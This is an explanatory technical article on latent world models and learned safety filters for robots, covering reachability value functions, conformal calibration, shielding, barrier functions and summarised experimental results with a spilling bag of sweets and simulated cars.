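# Latent world models for safe robot control: when a learned state representation contains the safety-relevant quantities

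## Hidden variables, world models and safety filters

A latent world model is a set of neural networks that a robot uses to predict the effects of its actions. One network, the encoder, compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another, the predictor, computes the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to failure. A latent safety filter runs this check on the latent state.

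Researchers combine world models with safety filters to handle hazards that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to write down as equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets by its bottom. Nobody has a convenient formula for when the sweets will spill, but anyone can label the images in which they have. A robot can learn both a world model and a failure detector from labelled images and recorded motions. However, the filter cannot act on a speed, temperature or fill level that training did not put into the latent state. Because no person chose what the latent state contains, nobody can simply look up whether a given quantity is in it.

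### A cart in front of a wall

A toy example contains most of the difficulty. A cart rolls towards a wall at distance d with speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b. Full braking brings it to rest after v²/(2b), so it can avoid the wall only if d exceeds v²/(2b). Here are three carts, each with 1 m left:

| Speed | Maximum braking | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
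| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | can stop |
| 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2.25 m | will hit the wall |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 1.25 m | will hit the wall |

A representation that keeps only d describes all three carts identically, though only one of them can still stop. None has touched the wall yet, so a contact detector doesn't flag any of them.

Measuring a cart's speed requires two images. If the camera takes them 0.1 s apart, the slow carts move 0.1 m between them and the fast one 0.3 m. No number of images reveals the brake strength of a coasting cart, because carts with good and weak brakes look identical until something applies the brake. After 0.1 s of full braking, the cart with the good brake has slowed by 0.2 m/s and the cart with the weak one by 0.04 m/s. If this happens only 1 m from the wall, the weak cart can no longer stop in time. A short tap on the brake 5 m from the wall would have revealed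 the difference early enough, with little effect on the cart's motion. What a robot can find out therefore depends on its past actions as well as on what its sensors measure.

### State, observation and belief

The *state* of a system is the collection of quantities that, together with the actions, determine what happens next, whether or not the robot can sense them. For the cart these are d, v and b. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, work with much the same definition. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, write the two ideas as a pair of equations:

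xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) and yₜ = g(xₜ)

Here x is the state, a the action and y the observation; f stands for the physics and g for the camera and other sensors. *Partial observability* means that the observations do not determine the state. In the simplest case, g maps two different states to the same observation, as with the three carts.

When one observation is not enough, a robot can draw on its history. The *belief* is the probability distribution over states given every observation and action so far. After an action a and a new observation y′, Bayes' rule updates it:

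new belief in x′ ∝ P(y′ | x′) × Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) × old belief in x

Suppose one cart in twenty leaves the workshop with a weak brake. The initial belief that a given cart's brake is weak is then 5%. Images of a coasting cart are equally probable with either brake, so the belief stays at 5% however long the cart coasts. A single braking test moves it close to 0% or 100%.

The belief is *sufficient* for control. If two histories end in the same belief, every future outcome has the same probability after either one, whatever the robot does next, so a controller that reads the belief loses nothing by forgetting the history. This does not guarantee safety, because the belief can still be uncertain. When it gives a 5% chance that a cart is bad, even a perfect controller has to choose between stopping the nineteen good carts in every twenty earlier than necessary and taking a risk with the bad one.

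In classical control engineering, a designer writes down the state variables and their equations of motion, and an estimator maintains a belief about the variables' values. The best-known estimator, the Kalman filter, keeps a best guess of the values and a measure of its uncertainty, uses the equations to predict how both change, and corrects them whenever a measurement arrives. If brake strength is one of these variables, its estimate stays highly uncertain until the brakes are first used, and the controller can leave extra distance until then. Kim and colleagues call such a variable a "known unknown".

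A learned latent state carries a different risk, because its list of variables comes from data recorded under partial observability. A variable that left no usable trace in the recordings may be missing from the latent state. Kim and colleagues call this an "unknown unknown". A model with random transitions may still learn that one braking in twenty goes wrong, but if its latent state doesn't represent brake strength, it cannot retain from one braking to the next the information that this particular cart has bad brakes. Designers forget variables too, but a colleague can read a designer's list and notice that the brakes are missing, which isn't possible with a vector of several hundred unlabelled numbers.

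### Three families of world model

The experiments on latent safety use three families of world model, which differ in what they are trained to predict and how far back their memory extends. Both differences affect which variables the latent state can contain.

**Dreamer.** The version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe is a recurrent model, meaning that it passes a memory vector h from each time step to the next:

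hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The encoder combines hₜ with the current image to produce a second vector zₜ, and the pair (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. Another network predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. The model can use this prediction in place of the encoder's output to simulate imagined actions without images. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Two more loss terms penalise the gap between the predicted and encoded zₜ. On its own, this penalty would favour a latent state that is trivial to predict and carries no information about the image. Reconstruction counteracts this, and Hafner and colleagues also switch the penalty off once the gap is small enough.

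The memory has no fixed limit. *DreamerPro* (2021), which builds on an earlier Dreamer, describes h as an encoding of all past latent states and actions. In principle, h could hold the result of a brake test from a minute ago and serve as a belief. Whether it does depends on training, which favours keeping a fact only if it improves predictions within the finite training sequences. These sequences are 64 steps long in the Dreamer models of Kim and colleagues.

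A world model's memory and training target are separate choices. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three models with the same recurrent dynamics, only one of which reconstructs images. The other two align latent vectors with one another. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports training Dreamer 4, a newer generation, on robot data. Kim and colleagues' robot experiments used the older recurrent design for a heating task and a model in the style of DINO-WM, the next family, for a pouring task.

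*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of images. DINOv2 divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. *DINO-WM* trains only a predictor, which takes the patch features of recent frames and the actions and predicts the features of the next frame. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. A decoder can turn the features back into images for people to view, but it plays no part in the prediction.

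The memory is a short window of one or three frames, depending on the task. Zhou and colleagues tested different window lengths on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher has to slide a T-shaped block to a target position. The planner succeeded in 76% of trials with one frame, 88% with two and 92% with three. They attribute the gain to velocity, acceleration and momentum, which a longer history captures better. The extra frames help for the same reason as the cart's second image, though in this task missing the speed reduces success rather than safety. Once the frames that show a brake test have dropped out of the window, the model has no record of the test.

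A frozen encoder also limits what the latent state can contain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch features with a single whole-image summary vector from the same kind of network, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. They suspect that the summary loses spatial detail.

**Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs).** Here the encoder and the predictor learn together, and the prediction target is the encoder's own output for the next frame. According to *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field, the point of moving from pixels to an abstract space is to avoid modelling noise that no one can predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a compact recent version. Its prediction loss is

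‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

where ẑ is the predicted vector and z the encoded one. On its own this loss has a useless solution. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect and the vector worthless, a failure that the field calls collapse. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second term that pushes the encoded vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The term keeps the vectors from all being alike. It does not dictate which physical quantities the spread consists of.

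The LeWorldModel encoder turns a single frame into 192 numbers, and its predictor reads a short history of these vectors. A safety filter that reads only the newest vector would therefore receive the cart's distance but not its speed, even though the predictor has the history needed to infer the speed. Toso and colleagues include motion in the encoder by giving it two consecutive images, the difference between them, and the robot's own joint or position readings.

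These families overlap. Maes and colleagues also count DINO-WM as a JEPA because it predicts features rather than pixels. The useful distinction for safety is whether the encoder is trained on the robot's data or is pretrained and frozen.

### What a safety filter does

Checking only for current failure is not enough, because an action that violates no constraint now can still bring the system to a point from which no later action prevents disaster, as with the cart at 3 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Nakamura and colleagues point out that after a hard enough yank on the open bag, the sweets will spill even if the arm slows down or turns the bag. For a moment, the camera image still shows nothing wrong.

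A safety filter therefore tests whether failure would still be avoidable after the proposed action. The *nominal policy*, which proposes actions to accomplish the task, can be anything from a learned program to a person with a joystick. The *fallback policy* takes over when the filter intervenes; for the cart, it is full braking. In one common design, the filter lets the nominal policy act until failure is about to become unavoidable, then switches to the fallback. Nakamura and colleagues detect this point with a learned safety value function, which measures how close to failure the robot will come if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

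Another design, model predictive shielding, does not need such a function. In Kim and colleagues' version, the world model predicts the latent states that would result from the nominal policy's next several actions, and a classifier assigns each state a probability of failure. If the highest probability stays below a threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise it switches to a predefined fallback, such as holding the arm still. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews model predictive shielding alongside two other methods that rely on a backup controller.

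All of this depends on the fallback being able to do what the filter's design assumes. If a cart is moving at 1 m/s and the filter hands over to the brakes 0.5 m from the wall, the good brake stops it with room to spare. With the weak brake, the cart hits the wall even though the filter intervenes as designed, because the brake can't stop it within 0.5 m.

A filter can err by accepting an action that leads to failure or by refusing a safe one. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a filter that refuses every action prevents a robot from spilling anything, but also prevents it from pouring. A low rate of accepted failures is therefore informative only alongside the rate of refused safe actions.

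A missing variable makes some error unavoidable. If the latent state contains only d, the filter has to treat the three carts alike. It can let them all roll on, which causes two collisions, or stop them all, including one that had plenty of room. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states more generally that a filter that reads only the latent state and the action makes the same decision about an action in any two states that share a latent state. If the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, however good its classifier.

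Mootz and colleagues also distinguish between information the observation lacks and information the encoder drops, which need different remedies. Two images are enough to determine the cart's speed, so if the latent state lacks it, the encoder dropped it, and a second encoder trained on the same images can recover it. No encoder can recover brake strength from images of a coasting cart, so the remedy is another sensor, a test of the brake, or a wider safety margin for every cart. Kim and colleagues further distinguish an estimation gap, where missing information hides a violation that is already happening, from a prediction gap, where it only prevents a forecast.

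### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A learned filter usually produces a score, higher for actions that look more dangerous, and refuses an action whose score reaches a threshold. *Conformal calibration* is a way to choose that threshold from recorded failures so that the filter accepts a new failure with at most a chosen probability δ. Mootz and colleagues state the rule as follows. Collect n failures that played no part in training and compute their scores. Let

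k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n scores.

With n = 99 and δ = 0.02, δ(n + 1) is exactly 2, so the threshold is the second-smallest score. If nothing distinguishes a new failure from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it scores below the threshold, which means ranking lowest or second-lowest, so the chance of accepting it is at most 2 in 100, as guaranteed.

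If δ(n + 1) is below 1, the rule has no k-th score to pick, so δ = 0.02 requires at least 49 recorded failures. Mootz and colleagues had 598 from a simulated maze. At the same δ, δ(n + 1) is 11.98, and they used the 11th-smallest score. Kim and colleagues calibrated a pouring robot on 50 real spills with δ = 0.12, for which the rule picks the sixth-smallest score. Failures are hard to collect on hardware, which is presumably one reason for the looser target.

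The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes the new failure from the old ones. This assumption is called *exchangeability*, and it means that the joint probability of the scores, old and new, does not depend on their order. It holds if the old failures and the new one are independent draws from one distribution and the scoring method was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. It fails if deployment differs from calibration in a way that affects the scores. If the cart's filter is calibrated on a dry floor, for example, the guarantee does not cover a wet one. Changing the controller can also break the assumption. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the extension to planner-proposed actions for future work.

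Even when the assumption holds, the bound is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new failures, so a filter calibrated on an unlucky set of 99 can accept more than 2% of new failures. It is also an average over kinds of failure, so the filter can accept a rare kind far more often than others. The bound applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If the filter evaluates 35 of them and has an independent 2% chance of accepting each, it has about a 50% chance of accepting at least one.

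The bound also does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. It holds for any score, even a random one, for which the threshold falls near the bottom of the range and the filter refuses about 98% of all actions, safe and unsafe alike. A cart filter that uses only the distance to the wall would do better than that, but it would still have to stop slow carts with good brakes far from the wall in order to catch fast carts and carts with weak brakes at the required rate.

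## How a safety filter is computed on a latent state

Conformal calibration sets a threshold on a score that must be computed separately. Nakamura and colleagues compute theirs using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Control engineers developed it for states they can write down, such as a position and a speed. Nakamura and colleagues keep the method's equation but replace its components with networks trained on images.

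### Reachability on a known state

An engineer first chooses a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. Distance to an obstacle is a common choice. The safety value function V then has to satisfy

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. The value of a state is its own margin or the best value that any action can lead to, whichever is lower. Followed from step to step, this makes V(s) the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

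The *unsafe set* contains every state with a negative value. It includes the whole failure set, because V never exceeds ℓ. It also includes states that are not yet failures but from which every sequence of actions leads to failure. The equation also gives a fallback policy, which takes the action that leads to the highest value in each state.

The cart from the previous section illustrates the calculation on a small grid. Let d be the distance to the wall in cells and v the speed in cells per step. At each step the cart moves v cells closer, and the controller either keeps the speed or reduces it by 1. The margin is ℓ = d. Failure means d < 0, where the size of d is how far into the wall the cart would have driven. The calculation starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. Each application is called a backup.

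| Distance d, speed v | Start (V = ℓ) | After one backup | After two backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The cart two cells from the wall at speed 2 reaches d = 0 on the next step whatever the controller does. The margin there is 0, so the first backup gives min{2, 0} = 0. In the second backup, braking leads to distance 0 at speed 1, which has a value of −1 after the first backup, while keeping the speed leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which has a value of −2. The better of these is −1, so the second backup gives min{2, −1} = −1. Further backups don't change this value, because a cart at speed 2 stops within two steps. The last two carts in the table are therefore in the unsafe set, although neither has touched the wall.

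These values are correct only if d and v are the whole state. If the brake removes half a unit of speed per step instead of one, the cart at distance 3 and speed 2 travels 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 cells before it stops. Its value is then −2 rather than 0, so a table indexed by d and v alone cannot be right for both brakes.

Grids also quickly become too large as coordinates are added. With 100 values per coordinate, a grid over three coordinates has a million entries, and a grid over six has a trillion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at six dimensions. One of the latent states that Nakamura and colleagues use has 544 dimensions.

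### Moving the calculation into the latent state

Building the world model starts with recordings of the robot. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of the robot arm: 1,000 of random motions, 150 in which it picked up the bag without a spill, and 150 in which it spilled the sweets. The recordings need to include spills because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

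**Margin classifier.** Nobody can write down a distance to "spilled", so a small network ℓ(z) learns the margin from labelled images. With z⁺ for the latent states of safe images and z⁻ for those of failed ones, the training loss is

mean of max{0, δ − ℓ(z⁺)} + mean of max{0, δ + ℓ(z⁻)}

In this hinge loss, a safe image adds nothing once its margin is at least δ, and a failed image adds nothing once its margin is at most −δ. If δ were zero, a network that outputs 0 for every image would have zero loss. Labelling took the lead author only about 2.5 hours because each recording needed at most one mark, at the frame where the failure begins. Frames before the mark count as safe even if the spill was already unavoidable. This is correct because the classifier has to learn only the failure set, and the backups add the rest of the unsafe set.

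The classifier's only input is the latent state z, so it can't separate two physical states that share the same z, even with more labels. Kim and colleagues call it a "central assumption" of latent safe control that the variables needed to model the constraint can be inferred from the latent state. Designers can try to influence what information the latent state contains. Mootz and colleagues distinguish filters that add a classifier to a frozen world model, filters whose safety labels also enter the world model's training loss, and filters with a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

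**Imagined rollouts.** The learned predictor now takes the place of f, and the equation becomes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. The average E is there because models such as Dreamer predict a distribution over next states; for a deterministic model it drops out. The robot doesn't have to spill anything more at this stage, since all further trial and error happens inside the model.

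Nakamura and colleagues start each rollout from the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded observation, because an arbitrary vector of 544 numbers may not correspond to any image the model has encoded. In a simulated driving task, they stop each rollout after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the training data. The filter can still learn about failures more than 25 steps away, because each backup uses the value of the next state, which already reflects what follows it.

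This step needs the latent state to contain whatever determines an action's outcome, which can be more than the classifier needs. A picture of spilled sweets is enough to recognise a spill, but forecasting one may require the weight of the bag's contents. When such a quantity is missing and the model has random transitions, the equation averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose the margin is 1 for safe states and −1 for failed ones, and one cart in twenty has a brake too weak to stop in time. The average value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which looks safe. Ganai and colleagues warn that a value learned this way in a random environment is not useful for hard constraints. Nakamura and colleagues mention replacing the average with the worst of several sampled predictions, which would help only if the model had learned that the bad outcome is possible.

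**Discounting.** Repeated backups from V = ℓ gave the right answer on the grid. A neural network starts from arbitrary values instead, and the equation alone doesn't always correct them. A cart parked at d = 3 can only stay where it is, so its equation reads V = min{3, V}. The correct value 3 satisfies this, but so do 0 and −10. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which Ganai and colleagues trace to work by Fisac and others in 2019:

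V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

with γ slightly below 1. For the parked cart, V = 3 is now the only solution. More generally, if two guesses at the value function differ by at most D anywhere, they differ by at most γD after one backup, so every starting guess converges to the same answer. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. *λ-Reachability* (2026) reads γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

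The discount gives distant failures less weight. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps away and −1 from then on, the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative only when γⁿ exceeds one half. At γ = 0.9999, the setting Nakamura and colleagues use, the value is negative for failures up to about 6,900 steps away. That is more than seven minutes at their robot's 15 steps per second, so the discount has little effect on the filter.

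**Reinforcement learning.** A table of values over 544 dimensions is out of the question, so a network called the critic estimates Q(z, a), the value of taking action a in latent state z and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Training repeatedly draws an imagined transition from z to z′ and moves the critic's output towards the target

(1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), Q(z′, a′) }

where a′ is the safest known action in z′. With three possible steering commands, as in the driving task, a program can find a′ by trying each. For a robot arm with continuous motions, a further network, the actor, learns to output the action that the critic rates highest. The actor then serves as the fallback policy. Nakamura and colleagues also squash the classifier's output into the range from −1 to 1 before this training, because the hinge loss leaves its size arbitrary.

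In a simulated sequence in which an arm topples two blocks, the learned value is already negative at step 14, when the blocks begin to tip, but the classifier detects failure only at step 28, when they have fallen.

V is a function of z, so all physical states that share a latent state receive the same value and fallback action. A value that is correct for the average case can be wrong for the robot's actual state, and so can the fallback action. For example, a full bottle may have to be turned upright at once, while an empty one can stay tilted. Nakamura and colleagues write that even with a perfect solution of the equation, the robot can only "try its hardest to avoid failure *in its representation of the world*". They claim no formal guarantee, because in practice the world model, classifier and value function can all contain errors.

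**Switching rule.** At run time, the world model predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the nominal policy's proposed action. The robot then executes

- the nominal action, if V(z′) > ε
- the fallback action, otherwise

In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in their simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for numerical errors and delays. A larger ε makes the filter intervene earlier, but it doesn't recover information missing from the latent state.

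### Model-predictive shielding

A filter doesn't need a learned value function if it simulates the near future before each decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced this approach for robots with known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception. Before each step, the filter, called a shield, simulates the proposed action and then up to N steps of a fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the fallback brings the robot safely to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. The robot therefore always has a known way to reach such a state, and Bastani proves that it stays safe forever if it starts in one.

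The latent version that Kim and colleagues use on a pouring robot performs a weaker check. It evaluates only the predicted results of the nominal policy's actions and never simulates the fallback in the world model.

Suppose the cart is at distance 3 from the wall and moving at speed 2. If it keeps that speed for one step, it reaches distance 1. A shield that predicts only this step detects no collision and accepts the action. Bastani's check also simulates braking from there, detects that the cart would hit the wall, and rejects the action. A latent shield can compensate by predicting further ahead. Kim and colleagues' world model predicts 16 steps, and the robot executes eight of them before planning again, so the check can miss only failures that occur more than eight steps after the executed part. Whether eight steps of warning are enough depends on the fallback. Holding the arm still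 may stop a slow pour in time, but it would not keep sweets from spilling out of a bag that the arm has just yanked upwards.

Shielding avoids the errors of a learned critic, and its fallback can be as simple as stopping. It still relies on the classifier and the predictor, so the latent state must contain the information both require.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the pouring robot, checks the constraints outside the latent state. It uses a frozen LeWorldModel, whose latent vectors, according to the paper, "need not expose" the physical quantities that constraints refer to. One added network converts predicted latent states into the vehicle's motion in metres and degrees, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. Conformal calibration on held-out drives gives the typical motion error, and the shield requires the whole band of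 possible positions around the predicted path to be free of violations. It also completes each path with a stopping manoeuvre, as Bastani's method does.

On a simulated task of parking a tractor with a trailer, the shield cut the rate of unsafe trials from 34.4% to 0% and raised successful parking from 60.4% to 82.3%. If the latent state lacked the trailer's angle, for example, the motion errors on the held-out drives would be large and the band would widen, making the shield more cautious. Training requires recordings labelled with the true physical state. The constraint must also be written as a formula, which is possible for collisions and jackknifing but not for spilled sweets.

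### Correcting actions smoothly

A filter with a hard switch can disrupt the task even when it prevents every failure. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes how such a filter "abruptly intervenes" with the fallback action when a violation is imminent. The fallback action doesn't take the task into account, so a robot that should lift a bag may stop lifting.

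*Control barrier functions* allow smaller corrections. In discrete time, a function B is a control barrier function if its positive region contains no failure states and if in every state some action a satisfies

B(f(s, a)) ≥ α B(s), with α between 0 and 1

The filter then picks the action closest to the nominal action among those that satisfy this inequality. With α = 0.9, for example, B may fall by at most a tenth of its current value per step, so the robot can approach danger, but more slowly as it gets closer.

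A reachability value function can in principle serve as a control barrier function. The equation V = min{ℓ, max V(f)} implies that the best action never lowers V, so wherever V is positive, at least one action satisfies the barrier inequality. But Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the value functions of existing latent filters work badly as barrier functions, for two reasons.

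The shape of the classifier can make the filter intervene late. The classifier's output is close to 1 for nearly all safe states and jumps to −1 at the edge of the failure set, and the value function has the same jump. In the grid example, a cart at distance 5 and speed 2 has a value of 2. Braking keeps the value at 2, while holding the speed lowers it to 0, so a filter with α = 0.5 would require braking now. If the margin is instead 1 in front of the wall and −1 inside it, both actions score 1, and the filter does not intervene until the next step, when full braking is the only option left.

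Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues support this with a theorem about the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the steepest slope it has anywhere. Write L_V and L_ℓ for the constants of the value and the margin, and L_f for the largest factor by which the dynamics can push two neighbouring states apart in one step. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

A smooth margin function therefore guarantees a fairly smooth value function. The paper interprets the theorem as showing that smooth values require smooth margins, but an upper bound doesn't establish this converse. The evidence for the converse is a numerical example in which a classifier margin produces a value function that gives nearly all sampled actions similar values. The theorem's condition is also strict. With γ = 0.995, the training setting, neighbouring states may move apart by at most about 0.5% per step.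 The paper acknowledges that learned latent dynamics may not satisfy this condition.

The other reason is that the critic learns from imagined rollouts of the safest policy known so far, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter uses the critic to evaluate actions close to the nominal policy's, such as grasping and lifting, and the critic's estimates for these are poor.

To smooth the margin, a loss term borrowed from generative image models penalises the classifier wherever its slope departs from a small target value along straight lines between safe and failed examples in latent space. Another loss term raises the margin for safe examples and lowers it for failed ones. The existing labels still fix where the margin crosses zero, and no more are needed. The nominal policy generates half of the imagined rollouts, which is meant to improve the critic. At run time, the filter scores up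 to 7,600 candidate actions with the critic in about 10 milliseconds and executes the acceptable one closest to the nominal policy's proposals, or switches to the fallback if none is acceptable.

In a simulated driving task, the slope penalty reduced the largest single-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 with no loss of accuracy. With the penalty, the barrier filter changed the nominal steering by an average of 1.1 when it intervened, 45% less than the 2.0 for hard switching with the same value function. Without the penalty, the averages were 1.3 and 1.5, a reduction of only 13%. The gap between these percentages somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit to the barrier filter, because hard switching also made larger changes with the penalty. The share of collision-free runs rose from 41% without a filter to 97% with the filter alone and 100% with the filter and the penalty.

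The hardware results make a stronger case. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Hard switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

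With the hard switch, every trial that would have ended in a spill ended in a failure to lift the bag. The full method steered the arm towards a safe grasp and succeeded in all 20 trials from the starting position where the nominal policy always spilled. From a position where the nominal policy wavered between safe and unsafe grasps, the full method still failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. The paper attributes this to corrections that moved the arm into situations absent from the nominal policy's training. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the robot spilled in 20% of trials when the critic was trained without the nominal policy's rollouts.

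Smoothing adds the assumption that distance in latent space reflects distance to failure. A classifier only has to put each latent state on the correct side of a boundary, but a sloping margin also indicates how far away failure is, and here that distance comes from straight lines in latent space rather than from physics. The paper explicitly assumes that an image is enough to tell whether a failure has occurred. If failure depends on a hidden quantity such as temperature, the margin could be smooth and still slope in the wrong direction. A later section covers what can be proved about barriers on latent states.

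### Constraints given as an image

All the filters so far have a fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the failure set at run time by showing the robot an image of what it should avoid. For example, if the robot is sweeping sweets across a table, the user can show it a picture of sweets in a forbidden corner.

The image passes through the encoder and becomes a latent state z_c. A further network, the projector P, maps both z_c and the robot's current latent state z to shorter descriptions, and the margin is

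ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim( P(z), P(z_c) )

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold, that is, if it resembles the forbidden image closely enough. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from pairs of images that people consider similar. The value function takes z_c as an additional input, and during training any recorded image can play the part of the forbidden one. The calibration covers only the similarity measure; Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value on the assumption that its errors are small.

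The method works only if similar latent states are also similar in what the user cares about, and raw latent states don't meet this condition reliably. In a simulated driving task, a filter that compared raw latent states judged 48% of the unsafe states to be safe, compared with 8% when it used the projector. The projector learned what to compare from the true positions of the car in simulation, and from the positions of the sweets in 300 labelled recordings on the real robot. Somebody therefore had to decide in advance that position was the relevant quantity, and a user who wanted to forbid a certain speed could not do so with this projector.

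Another of their experiments shows that avoiding a failure can take more information than recognising one. The similarity measure needs only the car's position, so the projector discards its heading. But a car next to an obstacle is in much more danger when it faces the obstacle than when it faces away. When Agrawal and colleagues also gave the value function and fallback policy only the projected descriptions, the fallback kept the car safe for only 50% of the starting states in which safety was possible, compared with 92% when it used the full latent states.

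The projector can select only from the information the encoder has kept. If the encoder does not distinguish hot pans from cold ones and a user shows the robot a photograph of an overheated pan to avoid, the robot will avoid either every pan like it, hot or cold, or none of them.

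## Demonstrations that latent safety filters can work

The evidence for latent safety filters is mainly experimental. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car, a simulated arm lifting a block, and a real arm lifting the open bag of sweets. It did well in all three tests. But the robot can observe more in some of these tasks than in others, so they are not equally good evidence that a learned latent state contains the information needed for safety.

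### A car with almost nothing hidden

The car drives at a constant 1 m/s, can steer left or right or go straight, and has to avoid a round obstacle. Its state has only three variables, two position coordinates and a heading, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact safety value function on a grid and check the learned filters against it. They trained one filter on 2,000 recordings of random driving, in which each observation was an image plus the car's heading. They trained a second with the same reinforcement learning method but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin function.

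| | True state | Images and heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, judged safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe, judged safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe, judged unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Starting states kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 score combines both kinds of error into one number, with 1 for a perfect classifier. The two filters score almost the same, but the image-based one makes fewer dangerous errors and more cautious ones. The last row gives results for the fallback policies from 250 starting states where the exact solution can avoid the obstacle.

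This is a good result for learning from images, but it provides little evidence about hidden variables, because an image from above shows the car's position, the observation included the heading, and the speed was constant.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting filter wrongly classified states as unsafe when only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. This error is on the cautious side, as expected, because a state's value comes from the best available action, so removing an action cannot raise it. By contrast, a missing state variable, such as a cart's brake strength, can cause errors in either direction.

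### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second test, a simulated arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but a run counts as a violation if either falls over. The nominal policy was a Dreamer agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling blocks.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a constrained-learning method. SQRL's critic estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks actions above a chosen threshold. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, and each was tested from 50 random starting arrangements.

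| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving it prevented three more violations but stopped the robot from finishing most runs. With the latent filter, the robot had the fewest violations and finished every run. The sample is small, though. Violations fell from 18 to 10 with the filter, but if the filter had no effect, a gap at least this large between two independent sets of 50 runs would still appear about 12% of the time.

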